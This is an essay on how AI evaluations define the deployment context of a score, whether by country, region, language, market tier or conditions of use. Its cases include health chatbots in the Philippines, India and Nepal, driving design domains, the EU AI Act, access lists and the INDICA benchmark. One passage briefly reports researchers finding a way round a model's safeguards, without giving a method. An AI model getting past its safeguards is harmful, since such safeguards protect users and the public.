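# What counts as a deployment context for an AI system: countries, regions or market tiers

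## Why an evaluation has to say where a system is used

An evaluation of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is a test meant to predict how the system will perform once others use it. Testers give the system a set of tasks, often questions, and grade its responses. They combine the grades into a score, which people use to draw conclusions, for example that a chatbot is accurate enough to put on a clinic's website. A benchmark is an evaluation whose tasks and grading stay fixed so that many systems can take the same test.

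The testers saw answers to a few hundred questions, but the clinic wants a conclusion about next month's patients. Measurement specialists use the term "external validity" for whether test results hold under real conditions. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government evaluation bodies, advises evaluators to decide the purpose of an evaluation before building or running it, and to keep the test as close to actual use as is practical. Even so, test results often do not hold in practice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment with more than 100 expert contributors, describes an "evaluation gap" in which benchmark results alone do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the world.

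### Whom a score is about

Every conclusion from an evaluation has a target population, meaning everyone it applies to. The term comes from survey statistics. Statistics Canada's guidelines *Coverage and frames* define it as the set of units about which somebody wants information. AI evaluators often leave it out. They write that a chatbot "answers 90% of health questions correctly" without saying which users the figure covers. Readers then assume a population themselves, probably the people they care about.

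The score alone can't settle the matter. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, explains why with a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Suppose every emerald examined before a certain date was green. This fits the hypothesis that emeralds are green, but it fits equally well the hypothesis that they are "grue", a made-up word for things that are green if examined before that date and blue otherwise. The two hypotheses predict different colors for emeralds first examined after the date.

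A benchmark result can also fit several descriptions of what a system does well. Suppose a chatbot does well on 300 health questions that nurses in Manila wrote in Tagalog, the language of that city and the provinces around it. This could mean that the chatbot is good at health questions in Tagalog, at health questions from the Philippines, or at questions phrased the way Manila nurses phrase them. All three descriptions fit the 300 questions, but they imply different results for a teenager in Cebu or a Filipino care worker in California. Another 300 questions from the same nurses would not show which description is right. Reynolds applies a principle from educational measurement, that validity belongs to a particular interpretation and use of a score and never to the test alone.

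In *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026) imagine someone using a large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) to make information about reproductive healthcare available in Tagalog. They argue that testing the model's Tagalog alone would be a poor guide to how well it would work for this purpose. It would be better to test it on reproductive-health prompts in Tagalog that take account of the social and cultural barriers people face in the Philippines.

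The chatbot is deployed once it is available to people outside the team that built it. Its deployment context is the people, place and conditions of use to which the evaluation's claim applies. These might be women in the Philippines who type questions into a phone, in private, with no nurse to check the answer. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines a related term, "deployment environment", as the use case together with its technical and institutional context, which includes users and places only by implication. Nobody can test every context separately, so evaluators list contexts by some unit, which may be the country, the region, the language area or a country's rank in a company's plans.

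After choosing a unit, testers still need a sampling frame, the list from which they draw places, people or questions. For *Evaluating Large Language Models' Responses to Sexual and Reproductive Health Queries*, Sharma, Khadka and colleagues (2026) had 9,035 people in Nepal ask two chatbots questions in Nepali between October 2023 and February 2024. Both chatbots were built on GPT-3.5, a model now long out of date. The users came from 45 municipalities and all seven provinces. That is wide reach for a health evaluation, but field staff found them in schools, mothers' groups, community meetings and the monthly meetings of community health volunteers. These settings were the frame in practice, so people who attended none of them had little chance of entering the study.

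Coverage is the share of the target population that belongs to a tested unit. Suppose the target is every household in the Philippines and the team tests only in Tagalog. The Philippine Statistics Authority reports in *Tagalog is the language generally spoken in 10.52 million households*, a release from the 2020 census, that Tagalog is the usual home language in 39.9% of households. Coverage is therefore about 40%, or somewhat better in practice, since many Filipinos who speak another language at home also read Tagalog. In the same census, the Authority found that only 56.1% of households had internet access. If the team recruits its test users online, it will miss Tagalog-speaking households without a connection, even though they count towards the 40%. Statisticians call this undercoverage of the frame, and it can occur even when the coverage figure is high.

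### One chatbot under four labels

A team that has tested the chatbot might report its score under "Tagalog", "the Philippines", "Southeast Asia" or "our priority markets". Each heading covers a different group of people, who ask different questions and sometimes need different answers.

The label "Tagalog" covers speakers wherever they live. About 1.7 million people in the United States speak a form of it at home, according to Axios' *The most popular U.S. languages besides English and Spanish* (2025), which draws on Census Bureau surveys from 2017 to 2021. A woman in Manila and a woman in California can ask the same Tagalog question about ending a pregnancy and need different answers. The Center for Reproductive Rights' map *The World's Abortion Laws* (2024) lists the Philippines among 21 countries that prohibit abortion altogether, while in the United States the law varies by state.

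The boundaries of the language are also disputed. *FilBench* (2025), a benchmark for Philippine languages, follows the national language commission in treating Filipino and Tagalog as two languages, although they are very similar and the separation is contentious. *Batayan* (2025), another benchmark, includes "Taglish", the mixture of Tagalog and English. If a health chatbot receives messages in Taglish, a test in textbook Tagalog doesn't measure how well it handles them.

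Defining the context as "the Philippines" rather than "Tagalog speakers" excludes Tagalog speakers in California and includes everyone in the country who speaks another language at home. Bisaya is the home language in 16.0% of households, Hiligaynon in 7.3% and Ilocano in 7.1%. Naming the country also changes the subject matter an evaluation should cover. *Assessment of country policies affecting reproductive health for adolescents in the Philippines* describes legal obstacles and social restrictions that keep adolescents from full access to reproductive-health services. A sixteen-year-old who asks whether a clinic will give her contraceptives is asking about Philippine law and clinics, and a test translated from American English is unlikely to contain her question.

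A single answer key can't cover "Southeast Asia". The Center for Reproductive Rights' map places the region's eleven countries in four legal categories for abortion. Cambodia, Singapore, Thailand and Vietnam allow it on request; Malaysia allows it on health grounds; Brunei, Indonesia, Myanmar and Timor-Leste allow it only to save the pregnant person's life; Laos and the Philippines prohibit it. A team could also report a Southeast Asian score after testing in Indonesia, Thailand and Vietnam, with no Filipino users or Tagalog sentences in the data.

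Readers can't tell which places a score for "our priority markets" covers until the company lists them. If the list includes the United States but not the Philippines, the score covers Tagalog speakers in California but not those in the Philippines. The company could also change the list next year and publish a score under the same heading that covers different people.

The closest real case of a mismatch between an evaluation and the place a system is used comes from India. In *Beyond the Rubric*, Dey and colleagues (2025) tested Myna Bolo, a chatbot that a Mumbai charity built to give reproductive-health information to women in an underserved community. They used 330 single-question items on reproductive health from HealthBench, OpenAI's set of 5,000 health conversations, each with its own marking criteria. Myna Bolo answered 244 and declined 86, some because they concerned places outside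 its knowledge base, such as Egypt or Germany. An automated grader gave the 244 answers consistently low marks.

Two reviewers who knew the setting found that the grading criteria called for American information where the chatbot had given Indian information. When asked about the law on breastfeeding in public, the chatbot said that India has no law against it and suggested a shawl for privacy. It lost marks for leaving out American legal protections. When asked which fish are safe in pregnancy, it named rohu and katla, which are sold in Indian markets, but the criteria called for fish sold in American markets. It gave the price of a contraceptive coil in rupees, while the criteria called for dollars and US insurance rules.

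These examples show that a benchmark can mark a locally correct answer as wrong. Dey and colleagues do not say how many answers the grader misjudged, so the effect on the total score is unknown. Some of the low marks also look at least partly fair. One woman had been crying every day since giving birth two weeks earlier, and the chatbot suggested herbal tea, warm milk and meditation along with seeing a doctor. Dey and colleagues still found HealthBench useful for locating weak spots.

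A foreign test can also leave out questions that matter locally, which is harder to notice because missing questions don't lower the score. Bhatia and colleagues give the example of tuberculosis, which is common in India and much rarer in parts of the West. An English-language health test translated into Hindi may lack the questions that Indian users have about the disease.

### Three ways to divide the map

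The country is the usual unit for governments and for anyone whose subject depends on national law. Nine of the ten members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science are countries; the tenth is the European Union. The medicines on sale, their prices and what a doctor may legally do often differ between countries, so the right answers differ too. In the Nepali study, an answer counted as culturally inappropriate if it mentioned a contraceptive unavailable in Nepal, and as outdated if it relied on a superseded law.

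Regions are groups of countries, and they suit organisations that want to pool work across borders. Bhatia and colleagues suggest that civil-society groups working on language models organise themselves by region, such as South Asia or Latin America, or by linguistic category, such as tonal languages. Linguistic categories are similar to language areas, which include speakers wherever they live. Researchers who build language benchmarks tend to use language areas because the difficulties they study, such as scarce training text or complex word forms, depend on the language.

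A market tier is a rank that a company gives to countries to decide where money, staff and testing go first. A company with users in a hundred countries has to start somewhere, but the ranking isn't meant to describe the people in each tier.

### The domain belongs to the claim

In *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue against running a test, reporting the score, and only then adding a line about where the test users lived. Their example is automated driving, where companies and regulators publish figures on crashes and on how human drivers took over. A crash rate comes from particular roads and weather. Engineers specify such conditions as the vehicle's operational design domain, and the rate describes driving inside that domain.

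Lin and colleagues argue that an evaluation's claim is incomplete unless it specifies the users, environments and conditions of deployment, because these define the population the claim is about. Specifying the domain, they write, "is part of the claim itself", and anyone who wants to extend the conclusion beyond that domain needs additional evidence. This differs from the usual approach in machine learning, where researchers treat a change of setting as a test of whether the system still performs well.

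Naming the test location in the claim itself puts the burden of proof on the developer. If an evaluator writes "The chatbot is accurate" and adds in a footnote that the test users lived in Manila, a press release will probably leave out the footnote. Readers will then take the claim to apply to everyone, and a critic in Cebu will have to show that the chatbot fails there. If the evaluator writes "The chatbot is accurate for Tagalog speakers in Manila", a developer who wants to offer it in Cebu has to provide evidence that it works there.

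Lin and colleagues propose that evaluators write an "evaluation contract" before interpreting any data. The contract specifies the capability in question, the opportunities the system had to fail, the domain, how the data were produced, and who had access to them. The evaluator starts with the decision the evaluation has to support and works back to the evidence. If a clinic in Cebu is deciding whether to rely on a chatbot, a team that starts from that decision will notice early that most of the clinic's patients speak Cebuano, whereas a team that starts by translating a convenient set of English questions will end up with a score for Tagalog.

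This is a position paper with one case study, and Lin and colleagues leave open how well the contract applies to other kinds of AI. But *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) supports the central point with much the same rule for experiments. It says each study should specify the population, task, organisational setting and AI implementation for which its findings hold, and what further evidence would be needed to extend them. Practice lags behind this rule. *Whose Good, Whose Place?* (2026), a review of research on AI agents for social good, found that none of the papers it reviewed on governance and institutions specified a geography under its strict coding.

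Some health information is the same everywhere. A copper coil, for example, works the same way in Manila as in Toronto. Reynolds allows background knowledge to show that some differences between places don't matter for a given claim. But the evaluator is then making a claim about both Manila and Toronto, with a reason for treating them together, and that reason applies to how the coil works, not to its price or the law on abortion. *Whose Good, Whose Place?* similarly recommends specifying whether a system that its makers call general is general across tasks, languages, institutions or resource settings.

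So the claim has to name the domain, which in practice means naming a country, region, language or market tier. The choice of unit affects what an evaluator can conclude and about whom.

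## Defining a context by place or by conditions of use

The description "women in the Philippines who type health questions into a phone, in private" combines a place with conditions of use. An evaluator could drop the country and keep the conditions, or add more conditions, such as an old phone, a weak signal or a grandmother in the next room. It isn't obvious where to stop, and people have long argued about whether any such list can be complete.

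### Why "context" is hard to define

Paul Dourish, a computer scientist at the University of California, Irvine, described the difficulty of defining context in *What We Talk About When We Talk About Context* (2004). Engineers building devices that adapt to their surroundings, such as a phone that mutes itself in a cinema, usually treated context as a set of facts about those surroundings, such as the location, the time and who else was there. Dourish called this approach representational and identified four assumptions in it: that context is information, so a program can store it; that engineers can decide in advance which kinds of fact belong to it; that the same kinds of fact matter every time someone carries out the activity; and that context is separate from the activity that happens within it.

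Dourish proposed an "interactional" view instead. A fact about the surroundings becomes context when it matters to what someone is doing, and people work out what matters as they go along. Suppose a young woman in Cebu, sitting next to her mother, asks a chatbot how to bring down a fever. Her mother's presence makes no difference to the question. If she then wants to ask about contraceptives, she may switch to English, use a euphemism or wait until later. Her surroundings haven't changed, but her mother's presence is now part of the context because it matters to what the daughter is trying to do.

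Dourish's argument is a convincing description of how people behave, but it is close to useless for planning a test. Evaluators have to write questions, recruit users and buy phones before the test starts, so they need a list of conditions short enough to test within their budget. If Dourish is right, such lists will miss conditions that arise only once people start using the system.

### Operational design domains

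Automated driving has some of the most developed lists of conditions. Under J3016, a standard from the engineering body SAE International, an operational design domain can cover weather, time of day, geography and the kind of road or traffic. In 2023, for example, California's Department of Motor Vehicles allowed Mercedes-Benz to offer its Drive Pilot system to the public on certain highways, in daylight, at no more than 40 miles per hour. The permit excluded city streets, construction zones and heavy rain or fog.

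"California" would have been a much worse description of where Drive Pilot works. Tests in the same place may have little else in common, as an example from Lin and colleagues shows. For years, companies testing automated vehicles on California's public roads reported to the same department how far they had driven and how often the automation had disengaged. Each company could choose its own vehicles, routes and surroundings, so the figures weren't a reliable ranking, although they looked like one because they came from one state under one set of rules. A company that kept to quiet suburban streets could report fewer disengagements than one that drove through central San Francisco, without having the better system.

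Lin and colleagues discuss a study by Kusano and colleagues that compared crashes over 7.14 million miles driven by Waymo vehicles with no human driver against benchmarks for human drivers. Vehicles that drive further have more chances to crash, and knowing the mileage makes it possible to adjust for this. The comparison still depends on whether the human benchmarks match the places, roads and conditions in which the Waymo vehicles drove.

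An operational design domain suits cars partly because a car can check many of the conditions in it. Sensors can measure speed, position, daylight and rain, and the system can hand back control or stop when the car leaves its domain. A health chatbot receives a line of text, so it can't detect whether the user is alone, whether she has understood the answer or whether a nurse will look at it. The chatbot's makers could write a similar list of conditions, but they would have trouble enforcing it.

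### Asking the people who will use the system

In *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification*, Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz (2026) propose getting the list from the people the system will affect. They call this process "context specification", and it comes before anyone chooses a test or metric.

The inputs describe the setting, including the people who decide about the system, use it or feel its effects, the system's purpose, the organisation's constraints and habits, its documents and logs, and the rules that apply. A team then collects people's concerns through interviews, workshops, surveys and documents. It groups and filters these into "constructs", which are properties or outcomes defined well enough to observe, such as over-reliance on the tool. Finally, it works out how the system's behaviour might lead to each outcome and what evidence would show this.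 Language models can help read the documents, but Holmes and colleagues think the team will usually learn about incentives, time pressure and informal workarounds only by talking to people directly.

The team writes up the result as a Context Brief, which records who is involved, how the work gets done, which decisions depend on the evaluation, what remains uncertain and what evidence could settle it. It also separates questions that the team can answer on a computer from those that require watching people at work. The brief is meant to constrain the later choice of metrics and contains no final metrics itself.

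Holmes and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical publicly owned rail operator that has 1,000 employees and hires rail operations controllers across 20 sub-national regions. It wants a system that ranks applicants and includes a chatbot to answer human resources (HR) staff's questions about them. The team turns concerns expressed in everyday language into constructs. The question of whether the tool saves time or creates rework becomes "productivity", and the worry that it shifts liability to frontline workers becomes "accountability".

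In the sample brief, HR staff have many applications and little time, can't see much of how the system ranks people, and are beginning to trust the top-ranked candidates by default. The brief joins these facts into "linking mechanisms", which are plausible routes from the system's behaviour to a result in the world. Under time pressure, staff may rely too much on the ranking. The chatbot's summary may fix their impression of a candidate. The ranking may also reward skills other than those a controller needs when trains stop running. To investigate these mechanisms, an evaluator would have to find out how often staff override the ranking and in which direction, whether anyone records this, and whether staff read the summary or the application first.

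A benchmark of ranking accuracy would miss most of this. A list of facts about the company from before it bought the tool would too, because staff develop the habit of trusting the top names by using the tool. That habit is context in Dourish's interactional sense, and somebody can get it into the brief by asking the staff or watching them.

The sample brief doesn't name a country. It refers to place mainly through the laws and standards the operator has to follow, and it mentions the 20 sub-national regions only as background. If managers in one region ignored the ranking and managers in another followed it without question, the brief would give an evaluator no reason to look for the difference.

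Holmes and colleagues acknowledge that a hypothetical case can't replace observation, that many organisations lack the skills for the process, and that the process relies on internal documents that are often incomplete or out of date. The process is also hard to scale. A rail operator can write one brief about its own hiring, but a developer whose model has users in a hundred countries would need thousands, with no obvious way to combine them.

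One way round this is to consult members of an occupation instead of a single organisation. Bhatia and colleagues describe Samiksha, an evaluation suite that Microsoft and the Collective Intelligence Project created with Accredited Social Health Activists, community health workers in India. These workers know how people look for health information and what gets in their way. Evaluators learned from them which terms people use and how long they like answers to be.

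### Devices, networks and noise

Interviews about work and habits can miss physical conditions, such as which phone a person uses. *Benchmarking AI for low-resource contexts* (Pant, Shah and colleagues, 2026), written for Wadhwani AI Global, concentrates on these conditions. It draws on AI projects in Indian public health, including systems that screen people for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lung condition, from recordings of speech and coughs. The models' results stayed stable in controlled tests, but in the field the reliability of their predictions depended more on background noise, the microphone, the person operating the system and the local infrastructure. Pant and colleagues give no figures for this, so their account shows that the problem occurs but not how large it is.

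They conclude that evaluators should test the whole deployed system. For a voice service, this means the recording, the software that identifies the language and transcribes the speech, whatever the service does with the transcript, and any fallback for when the connection fails. Evaluators would report separately how well each component works, whether users complete their task, and how far performance drops from reference to stressed to severe conditions. For speech, the stresses include louder noise, different phones, a wider range of speakers, people who switch languages mid-conversation, and lost data if the service runs over a network.

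The published result would then name the cheapest or weakest device tested, the network conditions and the worst result for any subgroup. Grouping people by conditions of use can produce very different groups from grouping them by place. For a voice service that runs over the internet, a health worker in Cebu with a new phone and a fast connection may have more in common with a colleague in Lisbon than with one two hours away who has an unreliable signal. A score for "the Philippines" would average the results for the two Filipino health workers.

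Even so, Pant and colleagues keep places in their scheme. They propose a one-page "benchmark card" for procurement committees, donors and policy reviewers. Its field for deployment context begins with "country or region", followed by the frontline user, device class and connectivity assumptions. This order makes sense for the intended readers, since an official in a health ministry has to decide about a country. Naming the country also gives some information about languages, diseases and clinics that a device class does not.

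### The "setting" in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers place and conditions of use in a single phrase. The Act imposes many of its strictest duties on "high-risk" AI systems, which include systems for sorting job applications. For these systems, Article 10(4) requires the training, validation and testing data to take account of what is particular to the "geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" in which the provider intends people to use the system. The provider is roughly the company that develops the system and puts its name on it. The duty applies "to the extent required by the intended purpose".

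Article 42(1) repeats the four adjectives. If a provider has trained and tested a high-risk system on data that reflect the system's specific geographical, behavioural, contextual or functional setting, the law presumes that the provider has met the requirements of Article 10(4). An authority that disagrees has to overcome the presumption.

The Act does not define any of the four adjectives. For the rail operator's hiring tool, the geographical setting might be the country, or only the regions within it where the operator has vacancies. The functional setting might be the shortlisting of controllers. The behavioural setting could plausibly be the habit of trusting top-ranked candidates, although it is hard to see how a data set assembled before deployment could reflect a habit that the tool creates. "Contextual" could cover any of these, or whatever the other three words leave out.

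Providers have considerable control over how the context is defined. The Act defines a system's intended purpose as the use that the provider intends, including "the specific context and conditions of use", as set out in the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documentation. So the provider describes the setting and then collects data to match the description. A cautious provider has a reason to write a narrow description, because it is easier to match. But organisations that deploy a high-risk system must follow its instructions, so narrow instructions mean fewer legitimate customers.

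Under the Act, the market is the whole Union of 27 member states, so a provider doesn't need a separate approval for each country. It could test a hiring tool on applicants to Portuguese railways, describe that as the setting, and lawfully put the tool on a market that includes Finland. A Finnish hospital that used the tool to hire nurses would be using it outside its intended purpose. If the provider instead advertised the tool for employers anywhere in the Union, it would need data that reflected the relevant differences between Portuguese railways and Finnish hospitals. The size of the market therefore doesn't determine the size of the context, and compliance with the Act is poor evidence that anyone has tested a system in a particular member state.

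As adopted, the Act applied these duties to a list of high-risk uses, including hiring, from August 2026, and to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the duties to no later than December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for the products.

### The New Delhi commitments

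AI companies made a looser promise, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, at the India AI Impact Summit in 2026. Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's minister for electronics and information technology, announced the commitments there on February 19. Thirteen developers signed, according to Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) in *For People, Planet, and Progress*, an essay collection from the think tank Carnegie India. A summary by the consultancy The Asia Group (2026) lists eleven signatories, which are Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and the Indian developers BharatGen, Gnani AI, Sarvam AI and Soket.

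The companies made two voluntary commitments. The first is to publish statistics on how people use AI, based on anonymised and aggregated data, before the next summit in Geneva in 2027. The second is titled "Strengthening Multilingual and Contextual Evaluations". ThePrint's *Leading AI firms, Indian innovators make ‘New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments’* (2026), a report from the Press Trust of India news agency, gives the fullest account of it. The companies will evaluate multilingual capabilities on "a subset of languages and cultural contexts", with flexibility over which tools and benchmarks to use and which AI systems to prioritise. They will also work with "local ecosystems" on evaluations for underrepresented languages and cultural contexts.

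Accounts of the announcement disagree on whether Vaishnaw said "countries" or "cultures". In the transcript in Digital Watch's *Announcement of New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments* (2026), he says the aim is for AI to work "across languages and across countries". ThePrint quotes him as saying "languages, cultures and real-world use cases", and IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* (2026) has almost the same phrase. The transcript is probably less reliable. It renders BharatGen as "Bharat Jain" and Gnani as "Jani", so "countries" may well be a mishearing of "cultures". Alternatively, he may have misspoken, and the agencies may have followed a written text. Singh and colleagues give a third version, describing the commitments as working "across geographies, cultures, and languages".

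There is no agreed list of cultures, so an outsider can't tick off the ones a company has tested, as they could if the word were "countries". The reported wording would let a company count India as one cultural context, or count Tamil Nadu, Hindu households or young people in Mumbai. It also doesn't set a minimum number of languages or require a company to explain why it chose its subset. A company could evaluate one model in Hindi and Spanish with a benchmark of its choice and fairly argue that it had kept the part of the promise about testing a subset.

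The Frontier Model Forum, the companies' own industry body, has since described context in more detail. Its *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), which covers cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, recommends that an evaluation capture the language, culture, institutions and threat environment in which people may use a model. This defines context by conditions of use, although several of the conditions vary by country. The Forum reads the New Delhi text as recognising a need for evaluations in underrepresented languages and cultural contexts, which again does not specify what unit counts as a context.

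Competitors might have refused to sign anything less flexible. The flexibility also makes sense because Cohere and Gnani AI have different products and users, so a fixed list of countries would suit one of them badly. But it makes the promise hard to check. Bhatia and colleagues welcome the commitments as a large step forward, but they point out that the commitments are nonbinding and worry that they could become a box-checking exercise. They want companies to publish detailed results and outsiders to run independent evaluations. The Asia Group expects companies to report progress through existing channels such as the Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework, a voluntary scheme in which developers describe their own practices. Readers won't be able to compare those reports unless companies name the places and people behind each "cultural context".

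### What places are good for

Conditions of use are usually closer to the cause of a failure than place is. Traffic noise can spoil a recording in Lagos or Leeds, and a tired recruiter can lean too heavily on a ranking in either city. An evaluator can predict trouble in a third city more reliably by knowing that noise caused the errors than by knowing only that the Lagos score was low. The case for conditions rests mainly on this reasoning and on field experience. Neither Pant and colleagues nor Holmes and colleagues tested whether device class or workload predicts a system's errors better than country does.

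Some conditions follow national borders. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a country with weak controls on access to biological materials. An answer that poses little risk elsewhere could give an attacker real help there, because the materials are easier to get. The law on contraception and the price of a medicine also vary by country. An evaluator could record each of these as a separate condition, but writing down the country and looking them up is quicker.

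Places are also much easier to list than conditions, which multiply. Five languages, three classes of phone, three network speeds and three levels of noise make 135 combinations. At 200 questions each, that is 27,000 answers to grade, without counting other conditions such as whether the user is alone or the recruiter is tired. The Frontier Model Forum recommends testing combinations of at least language, cultural context and the user's fluency or expertise, and these multiply in the same way. An evaluator has to leave out most combinations, and needs some idea of how common each one is to choose well.

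Information about conditions of use is scarce. No census counts the people who ask health questions on a borrowed phone, for example. A company can often see from its logs which devices and connections people use, but outside evaluators usually can't, and the logs leave out anyone whom a poor connection has already discouraged from using the system. The usage statistics promised in New Delhi could help if companies broke them down by device or network as well as by occupation or place.

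Rules are also easier to enforce when a context is defined by place. A regulator's authority usually stops at a border, and the regulator can fairly easily establish whether a company sells a product within that border. The Drive Pilot permit shows that a regulator can also enforce conditions of use when a machine can measure them. A regulator could require a chatbot to carry a warning that its developer has tested it only on fast connections, but would struggle to stop people from using the chatbot on slow ones. Governments already maintain national borders and laws, and their statistical offices publish population figures that an evaluator can use to draw a sample.

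## Countries as the unit

To build a country-based evaluation, an evaluator chooses countries, recruits people to represent each one, writes or collects questions, and reports a score per country. Readers can learn little about the earlier steps from the published scores, so it helps to follow one study from the start.

Liu, Samir and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Bad to Work All the Time?*, compared social norms written by people from four countries with norms written by GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model that has since been replaced by newer ones. They chose China and India for their large populations and distinct cultures, Iran as a smaller culture with its own traditions, and the United States as a Western country that English web text over-represents. These reasons are sensible, but the four countries are not a representative sample of any larger group, and an average across them would not describe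 any real population.

For each country, the study used the plots of 20 films from English Wikipedia. Three people per film read the plot and wrote three to five "rules of thumb" that they thought people in their culture would accept, such as that it is immoral to carry on an affair while married. GPT-4o also wrote rules for the same plots. Five new recruits then rated each rule in both sets for accuracy, specificity to the country, and stereotyping.

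"India" in the results means recruits who had lived in the country for at least five of the past fifteen years, though those who came through the online platform CloudConnect now lived in English-speaking countries. Liu and colleagues tried to compensate with "cultural priming". Before starting work, recruits looked at five images connected with the country, such as its flag or a festival, and answered questions about them. Priming may remind recruits of old habits of thought, but someone who left Chennai years ago may still not know what people there think now.

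Recruiting by nationality would have produced different mistakes. It would have included an Indian passport holder who grew up abroad and excluded a foreigner who had lived in Delhi for thirty years. Evaluators use nationality and past residence as proxies for culture because people can state them on a form.

The raters from each country found GPT-4o's rules about as accurate as the human ones, though the human rules for China did slightly better. They also found the human rules more specific to the country, but average specificity ratings for both human and model rules ranged only from 1.7 to 2.8 on a five-point scale. Much of what people wrote about their own country seemed close to universal to others from that country, so a score labelled "Iran" can depend largely on questions that aren't very specific to it.

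### Borders, statistics and access

The reasons for using countries are mostly practical. Laws and official statistics follow borders, and recruitment platforms can filter people by nationality or residence far more easily than by culture. OpenAI also used a country as the unit for IndQA, a benchmark about Indian culture and languages.

AI companies also decide country by country who may use their products. OpenAI lists the countries and territories where it supports its API, the interface through which developers build its models into their own software. Any location not on the list is unsupported, and people who use the API there may lose their accounts.

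The lists of supported countries differ by product and by company. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Supported Countries* includes Aruba and the Åland Islands, which its API list lacks. Anthropic's *Where can I access Claude?* omits Afghanistan, which appears on both of OpenAI's lists.

Access under these lists depends on where a person is. Anthropic offers Claude.ai only to customers "physically located" in a supported place. OpenAI warns in *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories* that someone who opened an account in a supported country may have trouble logging in while travelling in an unsupported one.

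Being in a supported country is no longer enough to give a business access to Anthropic's services. *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extended the company's ban to organisations that are more than 50% owned by companies headquartered in unsupported places, wherever those organisations operate. A firm in Singapore with a Chinese parent company can therefore lose access while other firms in Singapore keep theirs. Anthropic made the change because companies from unsupported places had kept using its services through subsidiaries elsewhere.

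In June 2026 the US government restricted access to two Anthropic models by nationality. The Commerce Department blocked foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 three days after their release on June 9, according to ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026). The government had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the order as covering any foreign national inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees.

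On that description, an American in Manila could have kept using Fable 5, while a Filipino citizen in California could not. In practice both lost access. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company could not reliably verify nationality in real time, so it suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all users. The government let a set of US organisations resume using Mythos 5 on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 became available again on July 1.

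For almost three weeks, a score for "Fable 5 in India" would have described a product that nobody in India could use. The interruption also gave governments a reason to think about AI country by country. *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a Stanford FSI memo from a workshop that Stanford and the Carnegie Endowment held on June 17, reports that reaction abroad centred on fear of an American "kill switch". It also reports that more countries want control over AI within their borders, partly to get systems suited to local contexts. Governments with that aim will probably want test results for their own countries.

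Access lists can help an evaluator set the outer limits of a target population, but they are a poor guide to who uses a system, as Anthropic's trouble with subsidiaries shows. A country's presence on a list means only that the company permits use there, not that anyone has tested the system on the people who live there.

### One answer key for India

A country-level score usually relies on the assumption that one answer key applies throughout the country. Madhusudan, More and colleagues (2026), in *Common to Whom?*, tested this assumption with INDICA, a benchmark about everyday life in India. They divided India into five regions (North, South, East, West and Central) and asked about eight subjects, including food, festivals, finance and traffic.

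The researchers drafted questions with the help of GPT-4 and edited them by hand, ending up with 611. Through the recruitment site Prolific, they found five people for each of five regions of India, all of whom had lived in their region for most of their lives. In October and November 2025, all 25 participants answered every question in their own words. If at least four of the five people from a region gave equivalent answers, that answer became the region's "gold" answer. The researchers dropped the 96 questions that had no gold answer in any region, which left 515 questions and 1,630 gold answers.

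Some of the regional differences would matter to a user. The North, West and Central panels said shops most often offer discounts at Diwali, the South panel said Diwali and Pongal, and the East panel said Durga Puja. A chatbot that tells a shopper in Kolkata to wait for Diwali may be giving her advice that suits Delhi better. On other questions the panels agreed, and all five said that tinted car windows are not allowed.

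All five panels had a gold answer for 132 questions, and the five answers matched on 52 of these (39.4%). Madhusudan and colleagues conclude that cultural common sense in India is mostly regional, not national.

The paper's abstract gives 39.4% as a share of "questions", which a reader could take to mean all 515. The figure is 52 of the 132 questions on which every panel agreed internally. As a share of all 515, those 52 come to 10.1%, but that would mislead in the other direction, because on the other 383 questions at least one panel failed to agree internally, which isn't evidence that one part of India differs from another. The paper's rates by subject run from 1.8% for festivals and rituals to 22.6% for traffic and transport. These must be shares of all the questions in each subject, since rates that are all below 23% can't average 39.4%.

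With only five people per panel, the results also depend heavily on who is chosen. Suppose 80% of people in every part of India share some practice, and the researchers draw each panel at random. The probability that at least four of five panel members mention the practice is 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵, or about 74%. The probability that this happens in all five panels is 0.74⁵, or about 22%, so INDICA would fail to record nationwide agreement for most such practices. A practice that only half the people in a sub-national region follow would also become that region's gold answer about 19% of the time.

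The real panels weren't random samples either, and Madhusudan and colleagues acknowledge that Prolific may favour English-speaking, digitally connected people. INDICA's South contains five states and three smaller territories, so a panel of five with one person from each state would include nobody from the territories.

The rule for matching answers probably matters most. Two panels counted as agreeing only if their answers described exactly the same practice, so "silk" and "silk and cotton" counted as a disagreement about which fabrics are auspicious for celebrations. GPT-4o first compared the answers under a looser rule that counted any partial match as agreement. Two of the researchers then reviewed every case under the stricter rule and removed many of the agreements. An appendix gives the counts before and after this review, although its total of 106 questions doesn't match the 132 in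 the main text.

| What counts as agreement in INDICA | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All five panels match, strict rule, main text | 52 of 132 | 39.4% |
| The same 52 as a share of all questions | 52 of 515 | 10.1% |
| All five panels match, strict rule, appendix | 49 of 106 | 46.2% |
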